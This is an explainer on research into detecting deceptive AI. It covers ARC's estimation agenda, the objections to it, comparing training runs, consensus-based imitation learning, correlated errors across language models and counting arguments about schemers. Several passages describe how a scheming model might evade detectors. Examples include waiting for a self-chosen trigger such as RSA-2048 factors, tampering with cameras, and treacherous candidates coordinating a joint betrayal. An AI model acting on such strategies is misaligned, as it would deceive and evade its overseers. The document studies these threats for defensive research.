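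An explainer that observed the search can record that this network was the highest of a million. The estimator has to accept this record without checking it, because no short explanation would make it checkable. ARC considered requiring explanations that can be checked, but the estimator would then take longer by a factor equal to the size of the weights, which is about a trillion for a model with a trillion parameters.

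Ordinary development also includes searches of this kind. For example, a developer may train several models and release the one with the best test results. This selection is part of T, just as gradient descent is, and an explainer given only the winning run would miss the selection.

Cryptography gives ARC another reason to want to monitor training. Most cryptographers believe any program can be rewritten so that no efficient observer learns more from its code than from its outputs. Analyzing a finished network scrambled this way would be hopeless. Wu and colleagues likewise expect estimates for trained or adversarially chosen networks to need access to the training run or to the adversary's selection process.

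### Two-layer networks

ARC's first serious attempt at networks that aren't fully random concerns a network with one very wide hidden layer, random first-layer weights W, and non-random second-layer weights v. *Competing with sampling* divides the task into two problems.

In the first problem, for every v, the estimator is given an explanation and must match sampling on average over W. In the second problem, gradient descent trains v to make the network imitate some target function, and an algorithm must turn the full training record into an explanation in linear time.

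In the first problem, v is fixed before W is drawn, but in real training W is drawn first. Gradient descent then fits v to W, so v can depend on chance features of W. Averaging over W for each fixed v doesn't automatically cover that case.

Cumulant propagation, ARC's method for random networks, should fail here because an arbitrary v can make high-order cumulants the largest. ARC instead uses a polynomial in the inputs to approximate the sum that enters the output unit. The polynomial's coefficients form one table for each degree, similar to the tables that Awasthi and colleagues estimated from examples. With 100 inputs, the degree-three table has a million entries. The cumulants of the sum determine the network's average output, and each cumulant is an infinite series of products of these tables.

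The explanation can include the tables, which fit as long as the hidden layer has more units than the number of runs m in the time budget. ARC also believes an explainer could learn the tables alongside gradient descent. The remaining difficulty is summing the series. Brute force works if the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input, but in November 2025 ARC was still looking for an efficient method for layers that are merely large. By late September 2026, it had published no solution to either problem.

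ARC has made more progress on problems without trained weights. It has roughly matched sampling at estimating the number of solutions to a random 3-SAT formula and the share of directions that satisfy a set of random linear inequalities. One of its methods needs less randomness than the others. It estimates the average of a product of functions, each of which is a weighted sum of a few parities. An adversary may choose the sizes of the weights, as long as their signs are random. ARC describes this as worst-case up to signs. This is a semi-random result, but it is not about a trained network.

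In its June 2026 status report, ARC said it did not fully understand any nontrivial problem about identifying structure and using it in an estimate. It added that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag".

### Trained weights as a typical draw

Since random networks are the easier case, ARC would like to treat trained networks as random too. It proposes that the explanation describe a more structured distribution, from which the trained weights look like a typical draw. Suppose every row of a weight matrix repeats the same 100 numbers. This would almost never happen if the weights were independent, but it is typical of a process that draws 100 numbers and copies them. An estimator that works on average for that process should work for this matrix. The explainer works out a distribution for each network, so the auditor doesn't have to assume one in advance.

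Such a description also compresses the weights, since the 100 numbers and the copying rule replace the whole matrix. *Competing with sampling* sketches a version in which the explanation is a much shorter program that quickly rebuilds the weights. The estimator checks that the program rebuilds them correctly, then analyzes the program. ARC hopes that any structure that could mislead the estimator would allow further compression. If so, a program that can't be compressed further should be as easy to analyze as a random one.

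The program has to be fast, or the idea becomes trivial. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. The rules of the games, the training code and the seed determine its weights, so a very short program can rebuild them, but only by repeating the whole training run. ARC suggests that the explanation might have to be a series of programs, each longer but faster than the one before. It is unclear whether an explainer could find them in about the time training takes.

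ARC itself raises an objection based on one-way functions. Suppose a network begins by computing a one-way function of its own weights, and the result controls the rest of its behavior. The result may have a simple structure while the weights look completely random. Since nobody can invert the function, the structure of the result doesn't help to describe the weights more briefly. ARC concludes that the approach doesn't quite work as stated, and that the explanation may need to compress the function's output here rather than the weights.

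### AlgZoo

ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, intended as test cases for this research. The networks ARC has studied the most take a list of random numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

The smallest of these models has ten parameters and takes two numbers as input, so its task is just to pick the smaller one. It scores each position and picks the one with the higher score. The difference between the scores follows a different linear formula in each of six wedges of the input plane. In four wedges, the formula guarantees the right answer. In the other two, two coefficients differ by about one part in 2,000, so the answer is wrong in a very thin sliver. Calculating the size of the slivers gives an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, close to the measured rate. This calculation takes only a handful of arithmetic operations, whereas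 sampling would need tens of thousands of inputs.

This method checks every region separately, and the number of regions can grow exponentially with the length of the list. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce this work for a 32-parameter network that reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. The resulting method was roughly as efficient as sampling.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out approximately what five of its 16 hidden neurons compute. One tracks the largest number so far, leaving out the latest, and others help compute the largest number apart from one particular entry. ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that is right 99% of the time. But it couldn't turn this partial understanding into a good estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the remaining neurons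 are densely connected, and the errors in ARC's approximations grow as the neurons get more complex.

ARC has posed this as an open challenge to match sampling on the 432-parameter network. An estimate for one network could be accurate by luck, so a method has to succeed on average over networks trained from different seeds, as in the train-and-explain principle. A test that is easier to run is to add random noise to the weights of a single trained network and average over the noisy versions, but this tests the method on networks that training didn't produce.

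ARC had published no solution by late September 2026, and it said that year that explaining the AlgZoo networks would be a huge milestone. AIcrowd runs a contest with ARC to improve such estimates. The contest uses random networks, but AIcrowd describes methods for trained networks as the ultimate goal and "remarkably hard".

### Matolcsi's objections and Christiano's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC until January 2025 and left because he had come to doubt that its plan could work. He explained why in three posts that ARC recommends.

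His main worry is which facts need an explanation. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did, and nothing inside the model explains this further. But if an explainer may accept such facts without explanation, it might also accept that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to, and so miss deception. Requiring it to explain everything doesn't work either. A model might encode that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without encoding that gravity causes both, and an explainer that had to find the connection could use all its resources on physics the model never learned.

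Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC no longer intends to accept any fact about a pure computation without explanation. For example, an estimator should be able to work out how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning. The explanation covers the structure that training created, and the estimator handles unstructured details by running for longer. Only facts about the outside world have to come from data, and ARC would prefer the simplest ones that account for the model's performance. The fact that "Obama" follows "Barack" is simple, but "this model always behaves well when asked" is about as complicated as the model itself, so the explainer should search for a simpler fact that accounts for it.

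This position is clearer than the one Matolcsi criticized, but it is also more demanding, because ARC now has to explain all the learned structure in a model. Christiano says ARC could test the preference for simple facts fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings. AlgZoo is such a setting, and ARC has not yet managed to explain the 432-parameter network in it.

A second objection is that the detector may raise false alarms at runtime. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Matolcsi discusses an AI system that guards a diamond while cameras watch the vault. A detector should raise the alarm if the cameras show the diamond for an unusual reason, such as the AI tampering with them. But if a thief arrives with a swarm of tiny robots and the AI defeats them with its own swarm, the diamond is also safe for an unusual reason, so the detector may raise a false alarm.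 Matolcsi suspects that even an unfamiliar type of drill could trigger one.

ARC's proposed remedy relies on tampering being fragile. If the AI had carried out only half of its tampering, some cameras would show the diamond and others an empty vault. If it had carried out only half of an honest defense, the diamond might be lost, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi points out that this fails if the thief also tampers with the cameras, because half of an honest defense would then protect only some of them, and they could disagree too.

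Because the detector looks for unusual reasons, it might also miss a real betrayal. A deceptive model behaves well because that helps it gain power, and it may later turn on its developers for the same reason. In ARC's current approach, an auditor would instead ask for the probability of a specific outcome, such as investigators finding something horribly wrong. This doesn't require a definition of "the usual reason", but it works only if the investigators would recognize the problem.

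Matolcsi's third objection is that some relevant facts aren't in the model. Suppose a model misbehaves when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 prompts. Multiplying the three frequencies puts the chance of misbehavior at about one in 10^11, but the true chance is higher if people who write unkind prompts also tend to write untrue ones. As *Low Probability Estimation* points out, this correlation is a fact about users, so no analysis of the weights is guaranteed to find it. The problem gets worse when a model searches the web or runs outside software.

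Christiano proposes learning facts about the environment from data, with methods like those that train the model. He argues that if the explainer learns everything about the environment needed to predict the model's training performance, it should learn at least what the model could have learned. That would help against a model that bases its plans on a correlation it knows about. It wouldn't give an accurate rate for accidental misbehavior that depends on a correlation neither the explainer nor the model has learned.

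Matolcsi put the chance that ARC's full plan works at about zero, and recalled that his colleagues usually said 10% to 20%. Christiano gives about a 10% chance that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. He thinks it very likely that good explanations of computational phenomena exist, but less likely than not that finding them is about as tractable as training. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. In a November 2026 interview (*Paul Christiano*; Patel, 2026), he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence.

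### Triggers that a model chooses

Under the matching sampling principle, an estimator is accurate on average over random questions, but a trigger that a model has chosen by reasoning is not a random question. Suppose a model misbehaves on one question in a billion and the estimator is completely wrong about that question. This adds only 10^(−9) to the average squared error. If V averages 0.1 and m is a million, the bound on that error is 10^(−7), so the estimator could miss the trigger and still satisfy the principle.

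Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem. He says that if somebody picks out a specific question that takes n bits to write down, the explanation may need another n bits to deal with it. This adds a negligible amount to an explanation with a trillion numbers, but somebody has to know which question to prepare for. For a model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, the question would take about 2,000 bits, which nobody can write down yet.

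If training wrote a particular password into the weights, the explainer might help, as it does with the unlucky seed. But a deceptive model's misbehavior may instead depend on how it reasons about whatever evidence it receives, and the explainer would then have to capture that reasoning. ARC's conjecture implies that it can, since training produced the reasoning, but the bound on the average error doesn't guarantee that the estimator is accurate in the few cases where the model misbehaves.

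Matolcsi also argues that a scheming model that plans for a future signal must have some estimate, perhaps only implicit, of how likely the signal is. That estimate is in the one episode where the model makes its plan, and he doesn't see how tracking averages over a distribution of inputs would extract it.

The auditor's question isn't random either. An auditor will ask how often the model causes a catastrophe, and developers hope to train models to lower the resulting estimate. Training would then depend on the question, but the principle covers only questions drawn independently of training. An estimator that is accurate on random questions could therefore be inaccurate on this one.

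## Failures that are independent between training runs

A developer who can afford several training runs can use the random seed more directly, by training the same kind of model more than once and comparing the results. The models all answer every query, and the developer investigates any query on which they disagree. This works however each run fails, as long as different runs fail on different inputs. The voting defense in the game with a random trigger also compares models, but it relearns them from the suspect model's own outputs rather than taking each from a separate training run.

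If two models each fail on 0.1% of inputs and their failures are independent, they fail together on one input in a million. Disagreement then exposes 99.9% of each model's failures. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If p₁ and p₂ are the failure rates and ρ is the correlation between failures, the probability that both models fail is

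p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together on about one input in 10,000, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent. Disagreement between the models still exposes about 90% of each model's failures. The gap between the correlated and independent rates of joint failure widens as failures get rarer. If each model fails on one input in 10 million, they fail together on one input in 10^14 under independence, but on about one in 100 million with a correlation of 0.1.

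Independent seeds don't guarantee independent failures. Let q(x) be the share of seeds that produce a model failing on input x. Two runs both fail on x with probability q(x)², so their joint failure rate over all inputs is

E[q²] = p² + Var(q),

where p is the average of q. The variance is zero only if every input is equally likely to defeat a run. If a tenth of runs fail on each of a difficult 1% of inputs, and no run fails elsewhere, the failure rate is 0.1% and the correlation is about 0.1, as in the example. If every run fails on the same 0.1% of inputs, the failure rate is unchanged, but both models fail on every trigger.

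### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Engineers of safety-critical software made the same assumption decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs from one specification, and the system acts on the majority output. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

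Students at two universities, nine in Virginia and 18 in California, each wrote a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

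The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent. One program from Virginia and one from California failed together 325 times, against an expected two, even though the correlation between their failures was only about 0.22.

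Some of the shared faults were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero, and forgot that the points also lie on a line when the angle is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another of their hypotheses, more worrying for machine learning, is that testing may catch faults peculiar to one program more easily than common ones, so that the remaining faults are disproportionately shared.

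They rejected independence for this problem, but not N-version programming as such. At most eight programs failed on any one input, so a majority vote of all 27 would have been right every time. But without independence, multiplying small failure rates to get a tiny one is invalid. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, add that experiments can't justify the independence assumption at the very low failure rates that life-critical systems require.

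### Acting only on consensus

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, assume that a correct model is among the leading candidates instead of assuming independence. Their learner tries to act as a human demonstrator would. It starts with a list of candidate models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight, and repeats the following steps.

1. It updates each candidate's weight according to how well the candidate predicted the actions that the demonstrator actually chose.
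2. It ranks the candidates by weight. A candidate enters the top set if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it.
3. For each possible action, it finds the lowest probability that any candidate in the top set gives to that action.
4. It takes each action with that lowest probability.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator to choose.

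If the correct candidate is in the top set and assigns a harmful action zero probability, the learner never takes that action on its own. However many other candidates favor the action, even if all for the same reason, they can only make the learner ask for help.

The correct candidate stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. If w is one in a million and α is one in a billion, that is 99.9%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the probability of asking for help tends to zero, in the sense that the expected sum of its cubes is at most

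A·(24/w + 12)/α³,

where A is the number of possible actions. With two actions and the same w and α, this bound is about 5 × 10^34, so it says nothing about any realistic period. Their toy example did far better. A learner with about half a million candidates chose restaurants for the clients of a travel agency, who would leave if the choices stopped matching their tastes. It asked for help about 487 times in 32,768 steps, on average over 20 runs, and no client left.

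Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no computer model of a real demonstrator will be exactly right, and that setting α requires an estimate of w. Ordinary training also produces a single network rather than a weighted list of models. A developer could imitate the method by training several networks and acting only where they all agree. This works if at least one run produces a good model. If half of all seeds produced a bad model, ten runs would all be bad about once in 1,000 attempts. More runs wouldn't help if the training recipe always produced a bad model.

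### Candidates that coordinate

Michael Cohen's *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), posted on the AI Alignment Forum, presented the method as a way to limit what a deceptive model could accomplish. Commenters mostly worried about treacherous candidates, which predict the demonstrator correctly until they detect a good moment to betray.

Paul Christiano objected that such candidates could dominate the list. If each betrays at a different moment, the learner has to ask for help once for each of them. Christiano thought it unsurprising if the correct model took perhaps a trillion bits to describe and a treacherous one took 100 fewer. There could then be about 2^100, or 10^30, simpler treacherous candidates. Cohen replied that a treacherous candidate must compute both the right answer and when to betray, so the part that computes the answer should be a simpler model by itself.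 Christiano answered that part of a program can be more complicated than the whole, since a short program can generate a long one and then run it.

Cohen also expected treacherous candidates to favor the same few valuable moments, so that one question would expose many of them. Spreading their betrayals over more moments would wear down the demonstrator with questions, but no candidate benefits from choosing a less valuable moment. Evan Hubinger asked why they couldn't coordinate by all imitating the correct model until it dropped out of the top set, and then betraying together. Cohen answered that with a low enough α, the correct model wouldn't drop out. Another commenter, Ofer, pointed out that candidates might cooperate because each would rather see a different deceptive model take control than have the experiment shut down. Cohen thought few would have that preference, because a world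 run by a model with other goals would contain little that they value.

The reply to Hubinger is sound about safety, because the bound of 1 − α/w holds however the other candidates behave. But coordination among treacherous candidates can still make the method ask too many questions to be practical. Lowering α protects the correct candidate from exclusion but also admits more treacherous ones, and each can trigger a question. Vanessa Kosoy sketched a variant that needs fewer questions when the demonstrator never acts randomly. The number of questions then depends mainly on the ratio of the treacherous candidates' total weight to the correct one's. Christiano accepted the analysis but saw a significant chance that this ratio is 2^100 or more.

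### Shared errors between language models

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, where random errors would match a third of the time, and 42% of the time on the second, where random errors would match 13% of the time. Matching errors are the right measure here because two different wrong answers would still reveal a problem.

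Being from the same company raised the rate by only two to seven percentage points. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy. They compared each model only with other developers' models, so that developers building new models from their old ones wouldn't explain the result.

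Gorbett and colleagues asked how much of this error a second model exposes. They applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of 15 models to read whether each model judged a statement true. Disagreement between two models exposed only about 40% of the more accurate model's errors. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of classifier, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

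The improvement was small partly because the errors were common. At error rates of about 20%, much of the overlap is due to chance. Nearly all the overlap between very rare failures comes from correlation, so the same drop in correlation would remove more than a quarter of joint failures. It is unknown whether correlations measured on ordinary mistakes carry over to rare misbehavior.

Some shared errors can be detected without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, this check can't detect the error, because two correct models would also agree on accepting one statement and rejecting the other.

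### Changing only the seed

Those comparisons mix differences in data, design and developer. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) changed only the random seed, comparing ten training runs at each of five model sizes, up to 410 million parameters. Average accuracy was stable in all but two of the 50 runs, but individual answers varied. Agreement between seeds was about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If answers are spread evenly over four options, two runs would disagree on about three questions in eight.

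When training runs often disagree for harmless reasons, comparing them produces so many false alarms that a rare trigger would be hard to notice. Comparing runs therefore works best on questions that good models almost always answer alike, such as whether a requested action is acceptable.

The random seed can also determine whether a model acquires an ability. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that mostly succeeded and a group that mostly failed. They then made 80 versions of a language model with 500 million parameters, each with different random weights in its last layers, and trained them all further on the same mixture of data. The versions formed two clusters, and only one learned to answer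 in multiple-choice format. With 1.5 billion parameters, all 80 versions learned it.

A comparison can use this kind of variation because the runs differ on a whole class of inputs outside their training. The larger models' consistency is good news about the ability, but it also suggests that there may be less variation to compare in larger models.

### Whether misaligned behavior recurs

The evidence on misaligned behavior comes from small numbers of runs. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports results for models fine-tuned on insecure code, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated questions. Models from three runs with different random seeds gave misaligned answers 4.3%, 1.8% and 2.8% of the time, while the original model never did. The behavior appeared in every run, though each rate is highly uncertain. All three runs started from the same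 pretrained model, so they may have inherited a common tendency that new pretraining runs would not share.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) studied models that learned to earn reward by exploiting flaws in their training tasks, with four or five runs per training method. In two comparisons between methods, one method's misalignment scores didn't overlap with the other's, so the method mattered more than the seed. *Why2Speak* (2026) found that the seed mattered more for a behavior unrelated to misalignment. Across three seeds of one reinforcement-learning recipe, the measured effect was +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and results varied more between runs than between the two training objectives.

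These are rates for whole runs, and a comparison also depends on which questions each model fails on. Two models that each misbehave on 3% of questions could misbehave on the same 3%. If their failures are independent, they both misbehave on about one question in 1,000.

### Seed, data and developer

Changing the random seed makes failures independent only if they depend on chance differences between runs. It offers little protection against corrupted data, because every run on the same data can learn the same backdoor. Training each model on separate data protects against this if the corrupted documents end up in only one of the sets. But separate datasets can still share patterns, such as the natural features that act as triggers in image classifiers, and each model has less data to learn from. Using another developer's model changes the data, the architecture and the later training, but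 the leaderboard results show that models from different developers still share many errors.

Deceptive models that choose their triggers by reasoning are even harder to tell apart. Two such models could both wait for the factors of RSA-2048 without ever having been in contact, because the factors would be a convenient signal for any deceptive model. The developer could then only hope that the models misbehave in different ways. Two programs with different hidden flaws do differ, but so do two programs written by honest models for the same task, and someone would have to work out which differences matter.

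## Whether gradient descent resembles a random draw or random noise

Comparing training runs exposes only what varies by chance between them, and several other defenses also depend on randomness in training. Gradient descent would supply the randomness these defenses need if it either picked a function roughly at random from those that fit the training data or added random noise to the weights, as in smoothed analysis. The standard method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), certainly involves chance, because it computes each step from a small random batch of examples.

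### The volume hypothesis

A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit the examples in many ways, some of which fail badly on new inputs. Suppose we drew random weights over and over until the network happened to fit every example. We would get function f with probability

P(f | data) = V(f) / V(data),

where V(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and V(data) is the sum of V over all functions that fit. V(f) measures how much of the space of possible weights computes f, so researchers call it a volume. The volume hypothesis says that among weights that fit the data, those that also do well on new inputs take up most of the volume. Almost any method of fitting the data would then generalize well.

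It would be more useful for detection if a stronger claim held, that SGD produces each function with a probability close to P(f | data). In one version of the game with a random trigger, the defender's guarantee improves greatly if the original function comes from a known distribution, and P(f | data) would be a natural candidate.

The experiments from before 2025 are mostly of historical interest, but they framed the debate. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) trained a small network a million times to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each run used the same 10,000 training images and stopped once the network classified them all correctly. They then recorded how each network labeled 100 other images, and counted two networks as the same function if all 100 labels matched, which allows 2^100, or about 10^30, possible functions. For comparison,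 they drew a million functions from an approximation to P(f | data) that is exact for infinitely wide networks.

The same few dozen functions made up 90% of the probability under both SGD and random draws. A function's two probabilities typically agreed to within a factor of ten. The 913 functions that appeared in both samples accounted for 97.7% of the SGD runs and 99.96% of the random draws. The average error was 1.9% for SGD and 1.6% for the random draws.

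This is strong evidence about ordinary behavior but very weak evidence about rare behavior. If a trigger occurs in one image in a million, the chance that 100 test images include one is 1 in 10,000. SGD and the random draw could therefore agree on all 100 images and still differ completely on images with the trigger. The remaining 2.3% of SGD runs produced functions that never appeared in a million random draws. If a developer is worried about a one-in-1,000 chance that training produces a deceptive model, that whole chance could fall within the 2.3%, which is 23 times as large.

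Mingard and colleagues also found that a network's errors on different images were approximately independent, so the chance that it misclassified several particular images was close to the product of the chances for each image. A hidden behavior would break this pattern, because a network that misbehaves on one trigger probably misbehaves on others like it.

### Guessing the weights

In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested the random draw directly. They picked every weight uniformly at random between −1 and 1, and repeated this until the network fit the training images. They used only 2 to 32 training images from two classes, because labeling by coin flips would fit 32 images only about once in 4 billion attempts. Their network had more than 10,000 weights, enough that it could have fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images.

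The guessed networks did about as well on the test images as SGD-trained networks with similar training losses, measured after rescaling the weights. The loss measures how far a network's outputs are from the correct ones, and it can keep falling after every label is right. Chiang and colleagues noted that SGD would do much better without matching for loss, because most guessed networks have higher losses.

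Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison had also put SGD at a disadvantage. With initial weights between −1 and 1, a network's outputs are so large that the loss is nearly zero as soon as the labels are right, so the gradients become tiny and training practically stops. The size of the weights doesn't affect guessing, because rescaling a layer of this type of network doesn't change its classifications. Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks on 16 images of zeros and sevens. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images, close to the 82.8% for guessing, but it reached 96.3% with the standard, smaller weights.

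They then ran SGD from guessed networks that already fit the data, and it improved nearly all of them. In this setting, the functions that SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume. Widening the networks also improved SGD's results but not those of guessing. Adding layers made guessing worse and did not help SGD.

### Newer tests

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, noticed that the unfavorable results came from tiny training sets, while a favorable result came from much larger sets. To study the range in between, they used networks with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, each either +1 or −1. They estimated how many of the possible weight settings fit the training data and reach a given test accuracy.

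Direct guessing would take far too long, so they used the Wang–Landau algorithm, a method from physics. It walks through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time, and each visit to an accuracy level adds a penalty that makes further visits to that level less likely. Once the walk visits all levels about equally often, the accumulated penalties show how common each level is. The longest calculation took 645 hours.

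For one network trained on handwritten digits, a typical random draw reached these accuracies on new images, compared with ordinary gradient descent.

| Training images | Random draw | Gradient descent | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap also narrowed in most of the other comparisons, and Pakman and colleagues conclude that gradient descent's advantage generally diminishes with more data. But for rare failures, the ratio of the error rates is a better measure than the difference in percentage points. In the table, the random draw makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images, and 2.2 times as many with 600. For the same network on pictures of clothing, this ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. So it is unclear whether the two methods' error rates converge in relative terms,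 even on ordinary images.

Theoretical results are also mixed. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) studies matrix factorization, a standard simplified model of a neural network. It proves that the volume hypothesis fails when the network is wide enough relative to its depth and holds when the network is deep enough relative to its width. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) reports that the solutions with large volume change as the dataset grows. A behavior that is typical of networks fitted to a small dataset may therefore be atypical after more training data, and vice versa.

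In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) applied random guessing to large language models by starting from pretrained weights. They added a little Gaussian noise to every weight and measured performance on tasks such as mathematics and programming. In models from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of random changes that improved performance rose steadily with size. Taking a majority vote among the 50 best of many noisy versions mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning with the same training compute. Some of the gain came from better answer formatting.

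This suggests that the last stage of training a large model could resemble a random draw from the neighborhood of the pretrained weights. It doesn't show that pretraining itself is a random draw, because gradient descent found those weights. The neighborhood is varied, in that the changes that helped most on one task tended to hurt on others, and this tendency also grew with model size. If versions of the model that are better at chemistry are common near the pretrained weights, versions with a hidden behavior may be too, but Gan and Isola didn't look for any.

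### Counting schemers

A well-known argument about deceptive alignment depends on how we measure the set of functions that training could produce. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. A well-intentioned model must have the specific goal its developers intended, but a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because each gives it a reason to perform well for now. The models that earn high reward therefore include "more" schemers than well-intentioned models, so other things being equal, training should produce a schemer. Carlsmith puts more trust in a vaguer version, in which the possibility of a schemer deserves substantial weight because there seem to be many ways to end up with one.

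Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't generalize. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. Almost none of the functions that fit those 992 examples can add, and one drawn uniformly at random would get only about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, because there are 19,999 possible sums.

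Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favor any. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

*counting arguments in ai safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the trouble with this principle. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and we draw a random chord. The chance that the chord is longer than the triangle's sides depends on how we choose the chord. It is 1/3 if we choose the chord's endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its distance from the center at random, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random.

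Choosing a neural network's weights at random gives very different results from choosing its function at random. In Peleg and Hein's experiment, networks with random weights that fit 16 images got 83% of new images right, whereas a function drawn uniformly from all those that fit would get 50% right on average.

Evan Hubinger, one of the researchers who named deceptive alignment, replied to Belrose and Pope that his argument is about weights or programs, not functions. Suppose a program is 1,000 bits long. If a table of memorized answers takes 500 bits, the other 500 can be anything, so 2^500 programs contain the table. If a general rule takes only 100 bits, 2^900 programs contain it. Counting programs therefore predicts that training finds the rule, so the addition example no longer refutes the method of counting.

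Steven Byrnes argues in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay that this way of counting may favor schemers, because leaving the goal open takes fewer bits than specifying helpfulness. Memorizing answers takes more bits with every training example, while a schemer can use the same plan for all of them. But a schemer also needs the ability to plan and deceive. Byrnes assumes a powerful model already has that ability. In a weak model, the extra bits needed for it would count heavily against scheming.

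Measures that penalize computation favor schemers less, since a schemer does extra work to decide whether to give the right answer. Belrose and Pope also point out that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer must change its behavior abruptly in response to subtle cues.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about which measure describes training. Volume is the best candidate researchers have tested, and by that measure schemers occupy a definite share of the weights that fit the data. Nobody knows how to calculate that share for a large model, and the experiments with image classifiers don't help estimate it, because none of those networks could scheme.

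### When a random draw would help a detector

Even if training were exactly a random draw, that would help a detector only if hidden behaviors were rare under the distribution being drawn from. Suppose that among weights that fit the data, one in a million has a hidden behavior. Training would then rarely produce one, and if it did, a second draw would almost certainly lack the behavior, so comparing the two would expose it. If the share were 90%, both draws would have the behavior 81% of the time, and comparing them would not expose it. Averaging over nearby functions would also fail if most of them misbehaved too.

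So we can't determine from the assumption whether a deceptive model is likely, but we can infer how that likelihood affects detection. EleutherAI tried to recognize misaligned models by their local volume, which was in effect a search for atypical models, but the method did poorly at separating misaligned models from aligned ones.

### Noise made of gradients

The idea that SGD adds noise is closely related to the idea of a random draw. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) explains that with the right kind of noise, SGD would follow a process from physics called Langevin dynamics. It would then visit each setting of the weights w with probability proportional to

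e^(−C(w)/T),

where C is the total loss, including any penalty on large weights, and the temperature T depends on the amount of noise. At a suitable temperature, this is a random draw weighted by how well each setting fits the data. The noise would have to be equally strong in every direction and the same everywhere in the space of weights.

Real gradient noise meets neither condition. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) describes SGD with a constant step size as moving toward an optimum and then bouncing around it, in a pattern with its own covariance. That covariance comes from the training examples. Let g_i be the gradient of the loss on example i. SGD moves along the average of g_i over a random batch, and the noise is the difference between this average and the average over all the data. For batches of B independently drawn examples, the variance of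 the noise in a direction v is

Var(v·g_i) / B,

where the variance is over the training examples. If v is perpendicular to every g_i, there is no noise at all in that direction.

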